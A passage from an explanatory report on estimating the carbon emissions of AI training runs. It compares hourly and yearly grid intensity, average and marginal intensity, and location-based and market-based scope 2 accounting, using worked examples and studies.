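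A 2% saving on the example run is 96 tonnes, less than the 480-tonne error from using the yearly average for a constant load on the two-level grid. A developer with a large, continuous run gains little by pausing it, and idle accelerators are expensive. Scheduling can save more for shorter jobs that can finish within a day. *AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026) scheduled 60 tasks for AI agents, programs that carry out long jobs in many steps, across the grids of Austria, California, Finland and Great Britain. With a 24-hour deadline, its schedule emitted 37.5% less than one that picked the cleanest grid at the start. With a three-hour deadline, it emitted 3.3% less.

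Yan and colleagues calculate emissions by multiplying the energy used in each grid and 15-minute interval by that grid's carbon intensity at the time, then summing the results. In 2025 the four grids averaged 164, 208, 68 and 174 g/kWh. With only these yearly averages, sending every task to Finland would appear to cut emissions by 56% compared with spreading the tasks evenly, but the extra saving from waiting for a cleaner hour would not appear.

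Yearly averages can also misdirect investment. On the two-level grid, suppose one project saves 1,000 MWh in clean hours and another saves 800 MWh in dirty hours. At the yearly average of 440 g/kWh, the projects appear to save 440 and 352 tonnes. At hourly intensities they save 200 and 480 tonnes, so a company relying on the yearly average would choose the project that saves less than half as much carbon.

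Some cloud providers have moved to hourly factors for this reason. According to Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology*, its location-based figures for customers multiply each hour's energy use by that hour's carbon intensity. Google recommends these figures to customers who want to choose when and where to run work. It uses the IEA's yearly national averages where hourly data are missing. Its market-based figures use only yearly factors, so a customer who reports only those would show no reduction from moving work to a cleaner hour.

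Moving work between data centres can appear to cut or raise emissions depending on whether the accounting is physical or contractual. *The Green Mirage* (2024) tested a system that sent users' requests to data centres on cleaner grids. The system cut emissions by up to 15.4% under location-based (physical) intensities, but could raise them by up to 3.1% under market-based (contractual) ones.

Hourly averages make the reported emissions depend on when the run took place. They don't determine how much carbon a change of schedule saves, because that depends on the marginal intensity, the emissions rate of the plants that respond to the change.

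### Hourly intensities are estimates too

The studies above treat hourly intensity as the true value, but no meter records it, so providers estimate it from reported generation, imports and assumed emissions for each fuel. Miller and colleagues multiplied each region's hourly output from each fuel by that fuel's average emission rate for the year. This method does not account for coal plants burning more fuel per kilowatt-hour when they run at low load.

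*Investigating the Impact of CI-Source Sensitivity in Carbon-Aware Resource Management Systems* (Ferreira, Iglesias Blanco and colleagues, 2026) compares two providers of carbon intensity data, Electricity Maps and Wattnet, in five places in Central Europe. Both use flow tracing and take most of their data from the same European platform, but their estimates for Munich differed by 87.4 g/kWh, or 33.1% of the Electricity Maps value, in one hour of 31 March 2024. The providers use different emission factors and zones, and they handle storage and missing data differently.

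A difference in one hour matters little for a long run. The example run uses 9.6 MWh in an hour, so a difference of 87.4 g/kWh in that hour changes its total by 0.8 tonnes. If the same difference lasted for all 1,250 hours, the total would change by about 1,050 tonnes, which is more than the error from using a yearly average for a constant load on any of the grids described here. Errors from different emission factors do persist like this, and hourly data does not remove them.

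Scheduling is more sensitive to the choice of data provider. Ferreira and colleagues simulated a system that sends work to the cleanest available site, using each provider's data in turn. The sites ranked in nearly the same order with both sources, with a correlation of 0.97, but the site that received the most work changed in 43.5% of cases. A small difference in the data can reverse the order of two sites with similar carbon intensities.

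Such estimates are now easier to check in the United States. In *Evaluating the Hourly Emissions Intensity of the US Electricity System*, Miller, Pease and colleagues (2023) published hourly generation, fuel use and emissions for the country's power plants, along with consumption-based intensities for every balancing area. Their method and data are open, so an analyst can recalculate a run's hourly emissions with other assumptions about fuel or imports and see how much the result changes.

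## What if the average covers other dates than the training run?

A large training run draws nearly constant power for days to months, so it uses electricity in both clean and dirty hours. This removes much of the error from ignoring the time of day. But a yearly average covers twelve months, while the run may last less than two, and the newest published average often describes a year that ended before the run began. For the example run, these two mismatches can easily make the estimate a quarter too high.

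### How steady is a training run?

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the typical load as a steep initial rise followed by a long period of generally constant high demand, with rapid swings on top. The swings occur because the accelerators work in step. Each one processes its share of the data, then waits while they all exchange results, so the power draw of thousands of chips falls and rises together. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the Virginia utility Dominion measured such a cycle on its grid at about 0.40 Hz, or one swing every 2.5 seconds, and that engineers first mistook it for a grid stability problem.

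Runs also pause to save checkpoints, copies of the model's state that let training restart after a failure. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* shows the GPUs of one server averaging over 600 W each while they trained a small language model, and just over 100 W during each save. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, found the same drop in runs that fine-tuned existing language models (trained them further on new data). They recorded the power of every GPU ten times a second in 1,788 runs. The main runs used only four GPUs each, so they are weak evidence of how a large cluster behaves.

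These swings hardly affect the carbon calculation, though grid operators have to worry about them. A 0.40 Hz cycle repeats 1,440 times an hour, and carbon intensity changes little within an hour. Checkpoints lower the average power but don't shift energy use to another part of the day. If the example run's servers fell from 8 kW to their idle 1.86 kW for two minutes in every hour, they would use about 2.6% less energy in clean and dirty hours alike.

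Some operators flatten the swings in power draw. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that fills the gaps with extra work, drawing up to 800 W. It removed the pulses entirely on a large training cluster. The electricity the program uses belongs in the run's energy total.

A failure that stops the run for hours could matter more. Suppose the example run stops for ten hours while the grid emits 600 g/kWh and makes up the work later at 200 g/kWh. The stop shifts 96 MWh and cuts emissions by 38 tonnes, less than 1%, and power drawn by idle servers would offset part of that saving. A stop in clean hours would raise emissions by a similar amount.

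Constant power is therefore a good approximation for a long run. It is also convenient because, as Newkirk and colleagues point out, power readings can rarely be retrieved months or years after training.

### Three sources of error

The gap between the factor an analyst uses and the run's true intensity splits into three differences:

**error = energy × [(factor used − average for the year of the run) + (average for the year of the run − mean over the run's dates) + (mean over the run's dates − true intensity of the run)]**

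The three differences always add up to the whole error because the inner terms cancel. The first comes from the factor's age, because the grid has changed since the year it describes. The second comes from the season of the run, because a few weeks rarely match a whole year. The third comes from the hour of use and, by the covariance formula, is zero for a constant load.

Suppose the newest factor in the tables is 430 g/kWh and covers an earlier year than the run. The average for the year of the run turns out to be 400 g/kWh, but the run takes place in a sunny spring, when the hourly intensities average 340 g/kWh.

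| Source of error | Difference (g/kWh) | Effect on the example run (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the factor | 430 − 400 = 30 | +360 |
| Season of the run | 400 − 340 = 60 | +720 |
| Hour of use | 340 − 340 = 0 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | +1,080 |

The developer would report 5,160 tonnes for a run that caused 4,080, which is 26% too high. Using the right year's average instead of the old factor would remove only a third of the error. The seasonal row also includes the small error from applying a generation-weighted average to a constant load.

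The hour of use still affects the emissions total unless the building's power is as steady as the servers' power. On the two-level grid, a PUE that rose in hot weather changed the example run's total by about 4%.

Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. If the same run took place in a dark, still winter with a mean of 460 g/kWh, it would emit 5,520 tonnes. The old factor gives 5,160 tonnes, which is 7% too low. The correct year's factor, 400 g/kWh, gives 4,800 tonnes, which is 13% too low. Updating the factor can therefore make an estimate worse, even though it removes a real error.

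The seasonal error largely disappears when a company adds up its emissions over a whole year. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that some respondents, commenting on proposed changes to the protocol's rules, argued that hourly and yearly methods differ little for organisations with stable, continuous power use. That is plausible for a data centre that is busy all year. If the grid averages 400 g/kWh over the year and 340 during the example run, it averages about 410 in the remaining hours. The yearly factor overstates the run's emissions by 720 tonnes and understates those from the rest of the year's work by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the company's total.

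### How old is the newest factor?

EPA released eGRID's 2023 data on 15 January 2025, more than a year after the end of the year they describe, and revised them two days later and again in June. EPA (2024) explained that the EIA finishes its survey data in September of the following year, and that EPA then needs about four months to compile and check the database. Earlier editions took longer, and the 2012 data did not come out until October 2015. EPA never issued an edition for 2013, 2015 or 2017, so at the end of 2019 the newest factors still described 2016.

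The next edition, with data for 2024, was due in January 2026. But EPA's download page, *Detailed Data* (2025), still listed the 2023 data as the newest when EPA last updated the page on 20 May 2026. Cornerstone's private update of EPA's tables does contain eGRID data for 2024. Someone estimating a run from late 2026 therefore has to use a factor two or three years old. If EPA returns to its usual schedule, it will publish the data for 2026 in January 2028.

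Official hourly data can be just as late. In the consultation, a few of the 471 respondents who commented on access to hourly emission factors said that official data lag by one to two years because of quality checks. They also warned that companies may have to recalculate old figures when revised factors come out. Grid operators and commercial providers publish hourly data much sooner, so a developer can use either their estimates for the dates of the training run or an official factor for other dates.

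For a single training run, the quick estimate is usually better. Its errors come mainly from the provider's method, while an official factor for the wrong dates adds errors from the mismatch. The developer can publish the run's energy, region and dates alongside the footprint, so that anyone can repeat the calculation once the official data are available.

### How fast does a factor go out of date?

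An outdated factor can be too high or too low, depending on the grid. EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026) reports that American power plants emitted 1,539 million tonnes in 2022 and 1,422 million in 2023. If generation had been the same in both years, a 2022 factor would have overstated 2023 emissions by about 8%. For the example run, at the 2023 average of 366 g/kWh, the overstatement would be about 360 tonnes.

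The trend reversed in 2025. Coal plants generated 13% more electricity than in 2024 and gas plants 4% less, according to EIA. Total emissions rose by 4% to 1,485 million tonnes, while generation rose by 3%, so emissions per kilowatt-hour rose by about 1%. A 2024 factor would therefore understate the emissions of a 2025 run by only 40 to 50 tonnes.

Regional grids can change much faster than national averages show. On California's main grid, gas output was 60% lower in early 2026 than in early 2024. If total supply was about the same, then for every 100 g/kWh that gas added to the grid's average in early 2024, it added only 40 in early 2026. Using the early 2024 average for a run in early 2026 would make the gas plants' contribution 2.5 times too high. For the example run, the excess is 720 tonnes for each 100 g/kWh that gas added to the old average, minus whatever emissions extra imports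 added. This change took two years, which is less than the age of the eGRID data that EPA was still offering in May 2026.

An analyst can partly correct an old factor by scaling it with newer national statistics. The EIA published its preliminary figures for 2025 in July 2026, well before any regional factors for that year. Raising eGRID's 2024 national average of 341 g/kWh by 1% gives about 344 g/kWh for 2025. The correction is riskier for a state or subregion, because its carbon intensity may be changing in the opposite direction to the country's.

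### Matching real training jobs to time and place

Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, made an early attempt to calculate training emissions for the actual place and time of use. They measured the electricity used by 11 training jobs, from image classifiers that took less than half an hour on one GPU to a language model with 6.1 billion parameters that ran for eight days on 256 GPUs. They calculated what each job would have emitted in 16 regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud at different times in 2020 by multiplying the energy used in each five-minute interval by WattTime's estimate of the grid's marginal intensity.

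Location made the largest difference. Training BERT, an early language model, for 36 hours on eight GPUs would have emitted 7 kg in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest. Over all the jobs, carbon intensity averaged 200 g/kWh in the cleanest region and 755 g/kWh in the dirtiest. The large model ran for 13% of its full training, and Dodge and colleagues estimated that a complete run would have emitted between 21 and 78 tonnes, depending on the region.

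The starting hour mattered for short jobs. Fine-tuning BERT took six hours, and in the Central US region, starting at midnight instead of 6 a.m. raised emissions by up to 8%. Dodge and colleagues also simulated shifting work to cleaner hours, either by delaying the start by up to 24 hours or by pausing the job whenever intensity is high. The table lists the average emissions savings across the 16 regions.

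| Job | Length (hours) | Saving from delaying the start by up to 24 hours | Saving from pausing, up to 24 hours longer | Saving from pausing, up to twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (DenseNet 201) | 0.4 | 25.9% | 27.1% | 3.1% |
| BERT fine-tuning | 6 | 14.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| BERT training | 36 | 3.4% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| 6.1-billion-parameter model | 192 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |

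A short job can run entirely in the cleanest part of a day, but an eight-day job runs through eight nights and eight middays whenever it starts. Even in the best region, delaying the large model saved less than 1.5%. A 24-hour delay would help the example run even less, because it replaces only 24 of the run's 1,250 hours. If the day it skipped were 200 g/kWh dirtier than the day it added, the run would emit 46 tonnes less, a saving of about 1%.

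Pausing looks more promising for long jobs, with simulated savings of up to about 25% for the large model in one region. But the simulations assume that future intensities are known perfectly and that paused machines use no extra energy. When the energy used by idle servers was counted, the example run on the two-level grid kept less than a third of its saving from pausing.

In the study, the emissions of the BERT training job changed little from month to month in each region. This is only weak evidence that the season of a run hardly matters for average intensity, because the same gas plants may respond to extra demand in June and in December while the grid's overall mix changes greatly. The totals are also too low because they cover only the GPUs, but this barely affects the percentages.

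Later work on language models has improved energy measurements more than it has matched carbon intensity to training dates. The team behind the Olmo models logged GPU power several times a second, but multiplied the total energy by a single factor for each site: 332 g/kWh in Texas, the latest figure from the local utility, and about 352 g/kWh in Iowa, the state average. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the training emissions of models on Hugging Face, multiplies computing power by training time and one regional factor, so two identical runs a year apart get the same estimate unless the factor changes.

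Research on scheduling AI agents still uses the finer method. Yan and colleagues use average rather than marginal intensities, and they also count the emissions from work repeated after an agent moves to another grid, which Dodge and colleagues left out. A service that runs an agent stores the text it has already processed, which cuts the agent's emissions by about 81%. Moving the agent can lose the stored text, so the scheduler moves it only when the cleaner electricity saves more carbon than the repeated work causes. With a 24-hour deadline, the schedule's emissions were 57.9% below the average of the four grids.

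## Should the figure use average or marginal intensity?

The example run's 4,800 tonnes are based on average intensity, which gives the run a share of everything the grid emitted. Marginal intensity counts only emissions from the power stations that would have produced less if the developer had not trained the model. On the large American grids that researchers have modelled, marginal intensity is roughly two to three times the average, so the choice can change the run's total by thousands of tonnes.

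*Consequential Electricity-Sector Emissions Impacts* (2025), a GHG Protocol consultation paper, describes two kinds of accounting. Attributional accounting divides existing emissions among the organisations that use the electricity, so it needs average intensity. Consequential accounting estimates how much an action changes emissions compared with what would have happened without it, so it needs marginal intensity.

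### Which power station responds to extra demand?

Grid operators generally use the cheapest available plants first. Wind, solar and nuclear plants cost little to run once built, so they usually produce as much as they can. Gas and coal plants are more expensive to run because they use more costly fuel, so they meet the remaining demand. Engineers call this sequence the merit order, and the last running plant in it is the marginal plant.

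Suppose customers on a small grid use 1,000 MW, and the operator meets that demand as follows.

| Plants, cheapest first | Output (MW) | Intensity (g/kWh) | Emissions per hour (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and nuclear | 500 (full output) | 0 | 0 |
| Gas | 100 (full output) | 400 | 40 |
| Coal | 400 (could produce 600) | 900 | 360 |
| Whole grid | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |

The example run adds 9.6 MW of demand. Only the coal plant can produce more, so it emits another 8.64 tonnes an hour, or 10,800 tonnes over 1,250 hours. The run also raises the grid's average intensity slightly, to about 405 g/kWh. An inventory based on that average would assign about 4,860 tonnes to the developer and the remaining 5,940 tonnes to the grid's other customers, whose electricity use has not changed.

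On a windy night, turbines might be able to produce more power than the grid can use, so the operator switches some off. The example run's power would then come from turbines that would otherwise be idle, and the marginal intensity would be zero. The average could still be 400 g/kWh, because coal plants are slow to restart and often stay on at low output. The run would cause no extra emissions, but an inventory using the average would show 4,800 tonnes.

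A grid can also be very clean on average and still meet extra demand with fossil fuel. If nuclear and hydro plants supply 95% of the electricity and a gas plant emitting 400 g/kWh supplies the rest, the average is 20 g/kWh. If the gas plant also meets the extra demand from the example run, the run's estimated emissions are 240 tonnes at the average intensity and 4,800 tonnes at the marginal intensity.

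The order of coal and gas depends on fuel prices, and the marginal plant can change within a single increase in demand. In *One number per hour is not enough*, Shi and Yan (2026) modelled the merit order of about 700 fossil fuel units in PJM for every hour of 2025. At 9 a.m. on 20 January, the marginal unit burned coal and emitted 960 g/kWh, but it could supply only another 47.5 MW. The next unit burned gas and emitted 400 g/kWh. The example run would have fitted within the coal unit's spare capacity. A 100 MW increase would have needed both units and emitted about 660 g/kWh on average, so the coal unit's rate would have overstated its emissions by 45%. For a 1,000 MW increase, the marginal unit's rate was more than 10% wrong in at least 60% of hours in every month except July.

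When power lines are full, several plants may have to change their output at once to meet new demand. In an example from PJM's *Marginal Emissions Rate*, a guide to the operator's own data, one plant raises its output by 130% of the new demand while another cuts its output by 30%. If the first burns gas at 400 g/kWh and the second burns coal at 900 g/kWh, the marginal intensity is 1.3 × 400 − 0.3 × 900 = 250 g/kWh. If the first is a wind farm and the second burns gas at 400 g/kWh, the marginal intensity is −120 g/kWh, so the extra demand lowers total emissions.

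### How far apart are the two figures?

Cote and Sun (2025), in *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, simulated a year of operation on the western US grid, including its transmission limits. The table compares their results with those for PJM.

| Grid | Average (g/kWh) | Marginal (g/kWh) | Example run, average (tonnes) | Example run, marginal (tonnes) |
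|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, January 2025 | 350 | 650 | 4,200 | 7,800 |
| PJM, July 2025 | 360 | 690 | 4,320 | 8,280 |
| Western US, simulated year | 202 | 672 | 2,424 | 8,064 |

Both studies may exaggerate the gap between marginal and average intensity. The PJM model leaves out transmission limits and puts coal on the margin in 45% to 49% of hours in January and July. PJM's own data for Ashburn, in northern Virginia, show marginal rates typical of coal in only 21% to 28% of five-minute intervals. Applying typical rates for each type of plant to those data gives roughly 500 g/kWh in January and 560 in July. At those rates, the example run would cause 6,000 to 6,700 tonnes, still well above the average-based figure.

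In the western model, dams run at about 81% of their capacity over the year, far more than real dams usually do. So the average of 202 g/kWh is probably too low.

Marginal intensity also varies widely within the western grid. It averages about 90 g/kWh in the Pacific Northwest, where spare hydro and wind power often meets extra demand, and about 710 g/kWh in the coal-heavy states further inland. Moving the example run from those inland states to the Pacific Northwest would cut the emissions it causes from 8,520 tonnes to 1,080.

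### How analysts estimate marginal intensity

Analysts cannot measure marginal intensity directly, because they would have to observe the same hour both with and without the extra demand. They use several methods to estimate it.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch data | identifies the marginal plants from the model that the operator uses to set output and prices | few operators publish the data |
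| Simulation | runs a model of the grid with and without the extra demand | the model simplifies the real grid |
| Regression | fits past changes in emissions to past changes in demand | gives a typical response, not the response in a particular hour |
| Prices | infers the marginal plant's fuel from the electricity price | plants burning different fuels can have similar costs |
| Differences | divides the change in emissions between two hours by the change in demand | treats every change in emissions as a result of demand |

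The last method can fail badly. If demand rises by 10 MWh while wind output falls by 50 MWh, a coal plant has to add 60 MWh and emits another 54 tonnes. Dividing 54 tonnes by 10 MWh gives 5,400 g/kWh, six times what the coal plant emits per kilowatt-hour.

Regression can correct for this by including wind and solar output. *A data-driven framework for quantifying consumption-based monthly and hourly marginal emissions factors* (Zohrabian, Mayes and Sanders, 2023) does so for California and also counts emissions from imported power. Its marginal factors for 2019 and 2020 range from 89 to 503 g/kWh, depending on the hour. Regression uses records of how the grid ran, including outages and full power lines, which simulations often leave out.

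*Spatial and Temporal Heterogeneity of Marginal Emissions* (Graff Zivin, Kotchen and Mansur, 2012) used regression to estimate marginal intensity across the United States from 2007 to 2009. It averaged about 549 g/kWh nationally and 1,043 g/kWh in the upper Midwest. The hours with the cheapest electricity tended to have the highest marginal emissions, so a developer who scheduled work to save money would often have increased emissions. The power mix has changed too much since then for these values to apply to a current run.

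PJM publishes a marginal emission rate for each location every five minutes, but warns that it describes only what has just happened. A customer might see that wind is marginal and use more power, but five minutes later the marginal plant could be coal. In Shi and Yan's analysis, the rate at Ashburn stayed in the same range (such as the range typical of gas or coal) from one interval to the next less than half the time. PJM also uses a yearly average emission rate for each plant, counts imports as having zero emissions and does not guarantee the data's accuracy.

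*Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (Wiesner and Kao, 2025) argues that these problems make the metric unsuitable for both accounting and scheduling. It quotes WattTime, which publishes marginal estimates, as saying that marginal emissions "are not directly measurable". Hourly averages are estimates too, but an auditor can check most of their inputs, such as how much power the gas plants produced. A marginal estimate depends on what a plant would have produced if a training run had not happened, which nobody can check.

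Wiesner and Kao would rather have grid operators publish the amount of excess power, meaning how much extra electricity customers can use before a fossil fuel plant has to generate more. This would help a developer decide when to run a job. But it would not give the emissions of a run in the many hours with no excess power.

### Short-run and long-run marginal intensity

The estimates above are short-run, meaning they assume the set of power stations stays the same. When demand rises and stays high for years, companies build new plants to meet it. Long-run marginal intensity includes the emissions of those plants and the effect of any changes in when old ones close.

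Many of the new plants may be wind and solar farms, so the long-run figure can be much lower than the short-run one. Gagnon, Bistline and colleagues (2022), in *Short-run marginal emission rates omit important impacts of electric-sector interventions*, compared the two figures for the electricity that new electric cars would use in the United States. The short-run estimate was 591 g/kWh, and the long-run estimates were 286 to 336 g/kWh. For the example run, the short-run estimate gives 7,092 tonnes and the long-run estimates give 3,432 to 4,032 tonnes.

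Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, tested the intensities by adding 31 patterns of demand to a model of the US grid over 20 years and comparing the resulting emissions with those each intensity predicted. The typical error was 131 g/kWh for the long-run rate, 201 for the average and 476 for the short-run rate, which overestimated emissions in every case. The test favours the long-run rate, because the same model produced both the rate and the emissions it was tested against. The average did fairly well partly because two errors happened to offset each other: it overstated new hydro and nuclear power and understated new wind and solar.

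Long-run estimates also depend on forecasts of policy and prices. If data centre developers mostly add gas turbines, as some are now doing on their own sites, the long-run intensity of their demand will be closer to that of a gas plant.

Gagnon and Cole suggest using long-run rates for changes that last about five years or more. By that rule, the short-run rate suits a 52-day training run in an existing data centre, while the long-run rate suits the decision to build the data centre. The boundary is less clear for a developer that trains one model after another, because its demand persists after each run ends. *Energy Emissions Accounting Methods Can Determine Whether Direct Air Capture with Storage Achieves Net Removal* (2026) addresses the same problem for plants that remove CO2 from the air. Their electricity use may count as short-run, long-run or both in a single year, so the study calculates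 both.

The GHG Protocol calls the two effects the operating margin and the build margin, and some methods combine them in a weighted average. If existing plants respond at 900 g/kWh and new plants would emit 200 g/kWh, equal weights give 550 g/kWh, or 6,600 tonnes for the example run. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from one margin to the other changes the total by 840 tonnes.

### The dispute over impact accounting

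WattTime and the energy data company REsurety have proposed that companies use marginal intensity to report their emissions, an approach called impact accounting. A company would multiply its electricity use by the marginal intensity to get its induced emissions, then subtract its avoided emissions, which are those that its clean power purchases prevent elsewhere.

Electricity Maps' *Why marginal emission factors are unsuitable for scope 2 accounting* (2024) gives an example against using marginal factors. In one hour, a wind farm produces 2 MWh and a coal plant produces 1 MWh, which emits 800 kg. One customer uses 1 MWh and another uses 2 MWh. Coal is on the margin, so the customers' induced emissions are 800 and 1,600 kg, which add up to three times what the grid emitted. The wind farm's avoided emissions are 1,600 kg, twice what the grid emitted.

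The second result makes sense because avoided emissions are measured against a grid without the wind farm, where the coal plant would have had to supply all 3 MWh and emit 2,400 kg. The wind farm therefore prevented 1,600 kg, provided the coal plant had enough spare capacity. The totals also balance if generators have their own accounts, because 2,400 kg of induced emissions minus 1,600 kg avoided equals the 800 kg that the grid emitted.

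Cote and Sun found the same balance on their western grid. Customers' accounts came to 419 million tonnes, although power plants emitted only 126 million. Generators and transmission lines each had accounts of about −147 million tonnes, which brought the total to 126 million.

The objection does hold if only customers' accounts are counted. In a company inventory, scope 2 is meant to divide power plants' scope 1 emissions among electricity users, but the users' induced emissions can add up to several times that amount. Giving generators negative scope 2 emissions restores the total but changes what scope 2 means.

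All three organisations sell emissions data, so they have a commercial interest in the rules. Electricity Maps sold marginal data until 2025, and its *About marginal emissions* explains that it stopped because of doubts about whether anyone could verify the figures. WattTime offers both kinds of data but provides its averages "for accounting only", and warns that decisions based on them won't necessarily reduce emissions.

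Lavalley, in *Optimizing electricity consumption with a marginal signal*, describes a test in which one of these companies, Electricity Maps, moved a load to the cleanest hour of each day in 12 grids during 2024. Choosing hours by average intensity cut the load's footprint by 7% to 50%, while choosing them by marginal intensity saved much less and raised the footprint in Denmark and Poland. But Electricity Maps calculated every footprint with average intensity, so choosing hours by average intensity was bound to show larger savings.

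Independent research confirms that average and marginal intensity signals often conflict. Lavalley cites a University of Massachusetts and MIT study that compared them in 65 regions. The signals moved in opposite directions in 55.4% of the regions, and only 1.5% had a strong positive correlation. The University of Edinburgh Business School (2025) reports a study of 29 European electricity markets that also found average factors can be a poor substitute for marginal ones when a user shifts its load.

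A study of a small test grid, summarised by Shi and Yan, gives the clearest case for using marginal and average intensity for different purposes. Moving data centre work according to marginal intensity was the only strategy that reduced the grid's emissions. Moving it according to average intensity left the total almost unchanged or slightly higher, and shifted about 1% of the accounted emissions onto other customers. But when the researchers used marginal intensity to assign emissions to customers, the assigned total was more than twice what the grid had emitted.

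Some AI research mixes the two purposes. *CATS*, the simulation that moved tasks between regions, uses marginal rates for both scheduling and accounting. Its savings figures estimate the change in emissions, but its totals cannot be compared with footprints based on averages. The same applies to the estimates by Dodge and colleagues, which also use marginal intensity.

### What the accounting standard uses

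The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's scope 2 guidance requires companies to use average rather than marginal intensity for location-based figures. The example run therefore appears in an inventory as 4,800 tonnes, even on the small grid where it caused 10,800. Companies may report avoided emissions separately from the three scopes. According to GHG Protocol (2025), this separation makes inventories comparable between companies and over time.

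The protocol's separate consultation on consequential methods ran from October 2025 to January 2026. It proposed this formula for the yearly effect of a company's clean power purchases:

**emissions impact = sum over all hours of (clean electricity bought × marginal intensity)**

If the developer bought 12,000 MWh of wind power on the small grid, it could report 10,800 tonnes of avoided emissions. The formula leaves out the 10,800 tonnes that the training run caused. The working group's original proposal included these induced emissions and subtracted one figure from the other, which would give zero here.

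GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026), a summary of the feedback, reports that 63% of the 133 respondents who answered the question about the formula said it was not appropriate. Many objected that it needs too much data or leaves out induced emissions. Center for Resource Solutions' *GHG Protocol Consequential Consultation Responses* (2026) suggests labelling three results separately: short-term avoided emissions, long-term avoided emissions, and the net effect after counting the emissions that the company's own demand causes.

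The consultation also covered additionality, the condition that a project would not have gone ahead without the company's support. If the wind farm would have been built anyway, the developer's purchase avoids no emissions. Of the respondents who rated a test that excludes projects already required by law, 64% wanted it to be compulsory.

Respondents were divided on how detailed the marginal rates should be, with 38% choosing yearly rates and 37% hourly ones.

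## Why can one training run be reported as thousands of tonnes or as zero?

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol keeps marginal intensity out of scope 2, but most companies still have two averages to report, according to the Protocol's summary of its current guidance, from 2015. The location-based figure reflects the local grid, and the market-based figure reflects the company's contracts. A company has to publish both if it operates anywhere that buyers can get contracts or certificates for power from a particular source.

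Depending on what the developer bought, the example run's market-based figure can be anything from zero to more than the location-based 4,800 tonnes.

### The two calculations

The location-based calculation uses the formula from the first section, with the grid's average intensity as the last factor. According to Green-e (2025), a programme that certifies renewable electricity, this average covers all the generating plants in the region, no matter who bought their output. Signing a contract with a wind farm therefore doesn't directly change a company's location-based figure.

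The market-based calculation splits the energy into a part that contracts cover and a part that they don't:

**market-based emissions = sum of (contracted energy × its contract's factor) + uncovered energy × residual mix**

A contract's factor is the carbon intensity of the source it names, which is zero for wind and solar power. The residual mix is the intensity of the grid's generation excluding the clean power that customers have claimed. The table applies both methods to the example run's 12,000 MWh, with a grid average of 400 g/kWh and a residual mix of 450 g/kWh.

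| Method and purchases | Covered energy | Uncovered energy | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based, any purchases | not counted separately | 12,000 MWh × 400 | 4,800 |
| Market-based, wind certificates for all the energy | 12,000 MWh × 0 | none | 0 |
| Market-based, wind certificates for 60% | 7,200 MWh × 0 | 4,800 MWh × 450 | 2,160 |
| Market-based, supplier's product that is half wind and half gas | 12,000 MWh × 200 | none | 2,400 |
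| Market-based, no purchases | none | 12,000 MWh × 450 | 5,400 |

The servers use the same electricity from the same grid in every row.

### Why the residual mix matters

The residual mix stops two customers from claiming the same clean power. Suppose a grid generates 108,000 MWh during the run's 1,250 hours. A wind farm supplies 12,000 MWh of that, and the other plants emit 43,200 tonnes.

- Grid average: 43,200 tonnes ÷ 108,000 MWh = 400 g/kWh
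- Residual mix, if a customer claims all the wind power: 43,200 tonnes ÷ 96,000 MWh = 450 g/kWh

If the developer buys the wind farm's certificates, it reports zero. The other customers use 96,000 MWh. If they calculate their emissions with the residual mix, they report 43,200 tonnes, the grid's entire emissions. If they use the grid average instead, they report 38,400 tonnes. The missing 4,800 tonnes are the example run's location-based emissions, which no customer counts in its market-based total.

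This happens in practice because complete residual mixes exist only for Europe. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on the 2025 figures of Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes Alphabet's warning that the lack of residual mixes elsewhere may lead to double counting between electricity users. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) lists residual-mix factors only for European countries and grid averages for all other markets. Amazon uses Green-e's residual mix for the United States, which removes only the sales that Green-e itself certifies, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* for Amazon. If the developer of the example run bought certificates for 60% of its energy and used the grid average for the rest, it would report 1,920 tonnes instead of 2,160.

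### What companies buy

Most market-based claims rest on energy attribute certificates, each of which records that a plant generated one megawatt-hour from a given source. The plant's owner can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The buyer then retires it, taking it off the market so that nobody else can use it. Meta has described retiring one certificate for every megawatt-hour its operations use.

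Companies get certificates, or an equivalent claim, in three main ways:

- **Unbundled certificates** come without any electricity. The developer keeps buying ordinary power from its utility and buys certificates from a wind farm that may be in another state.
- **Power purchase agreements** commit a company to buying a plant's output at an agreed price, often for 10 to 20 years, and usually include the certificates. The plant may supply a different grid from the one that the data centre uses.
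- **Supplier tariffs** are products from an electricity company that has matched them to particular plants. WRI's *Scope 2* gives the example of EDF Energy, which sells low-carbon products from nuclear and renewable plants. WRI, the World Resources Institute, is one of the two organisations behind the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

The guidance sets eight quality criteria for these instruments. For example, only one customer may claim each megawatt-hour, and the certificate must come from the same market as the consumption and from about the same period. The criteria don't require a plant to be new, so a certificate from an old dam lowers the market-based figure as much as one from a new solar farm.

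### Matching over a whole year

In practice, companies count a year's certificates against a year's electricity use and usually treat the United States as one market. A certificate for solar power generated in California at noon in June can therefore cover electricity that a data centre in Virginia used at midnight in January, even though the two states are on separate grids.

The mismatch in time can be large for a single training run. A solar farm that generates 12,000 MWh a year produces about 1,700 MWh in an average 52 days. If the developer uses all of that year's certificates for the example run, about 86% of them come from power generated before the run started or after it ended.

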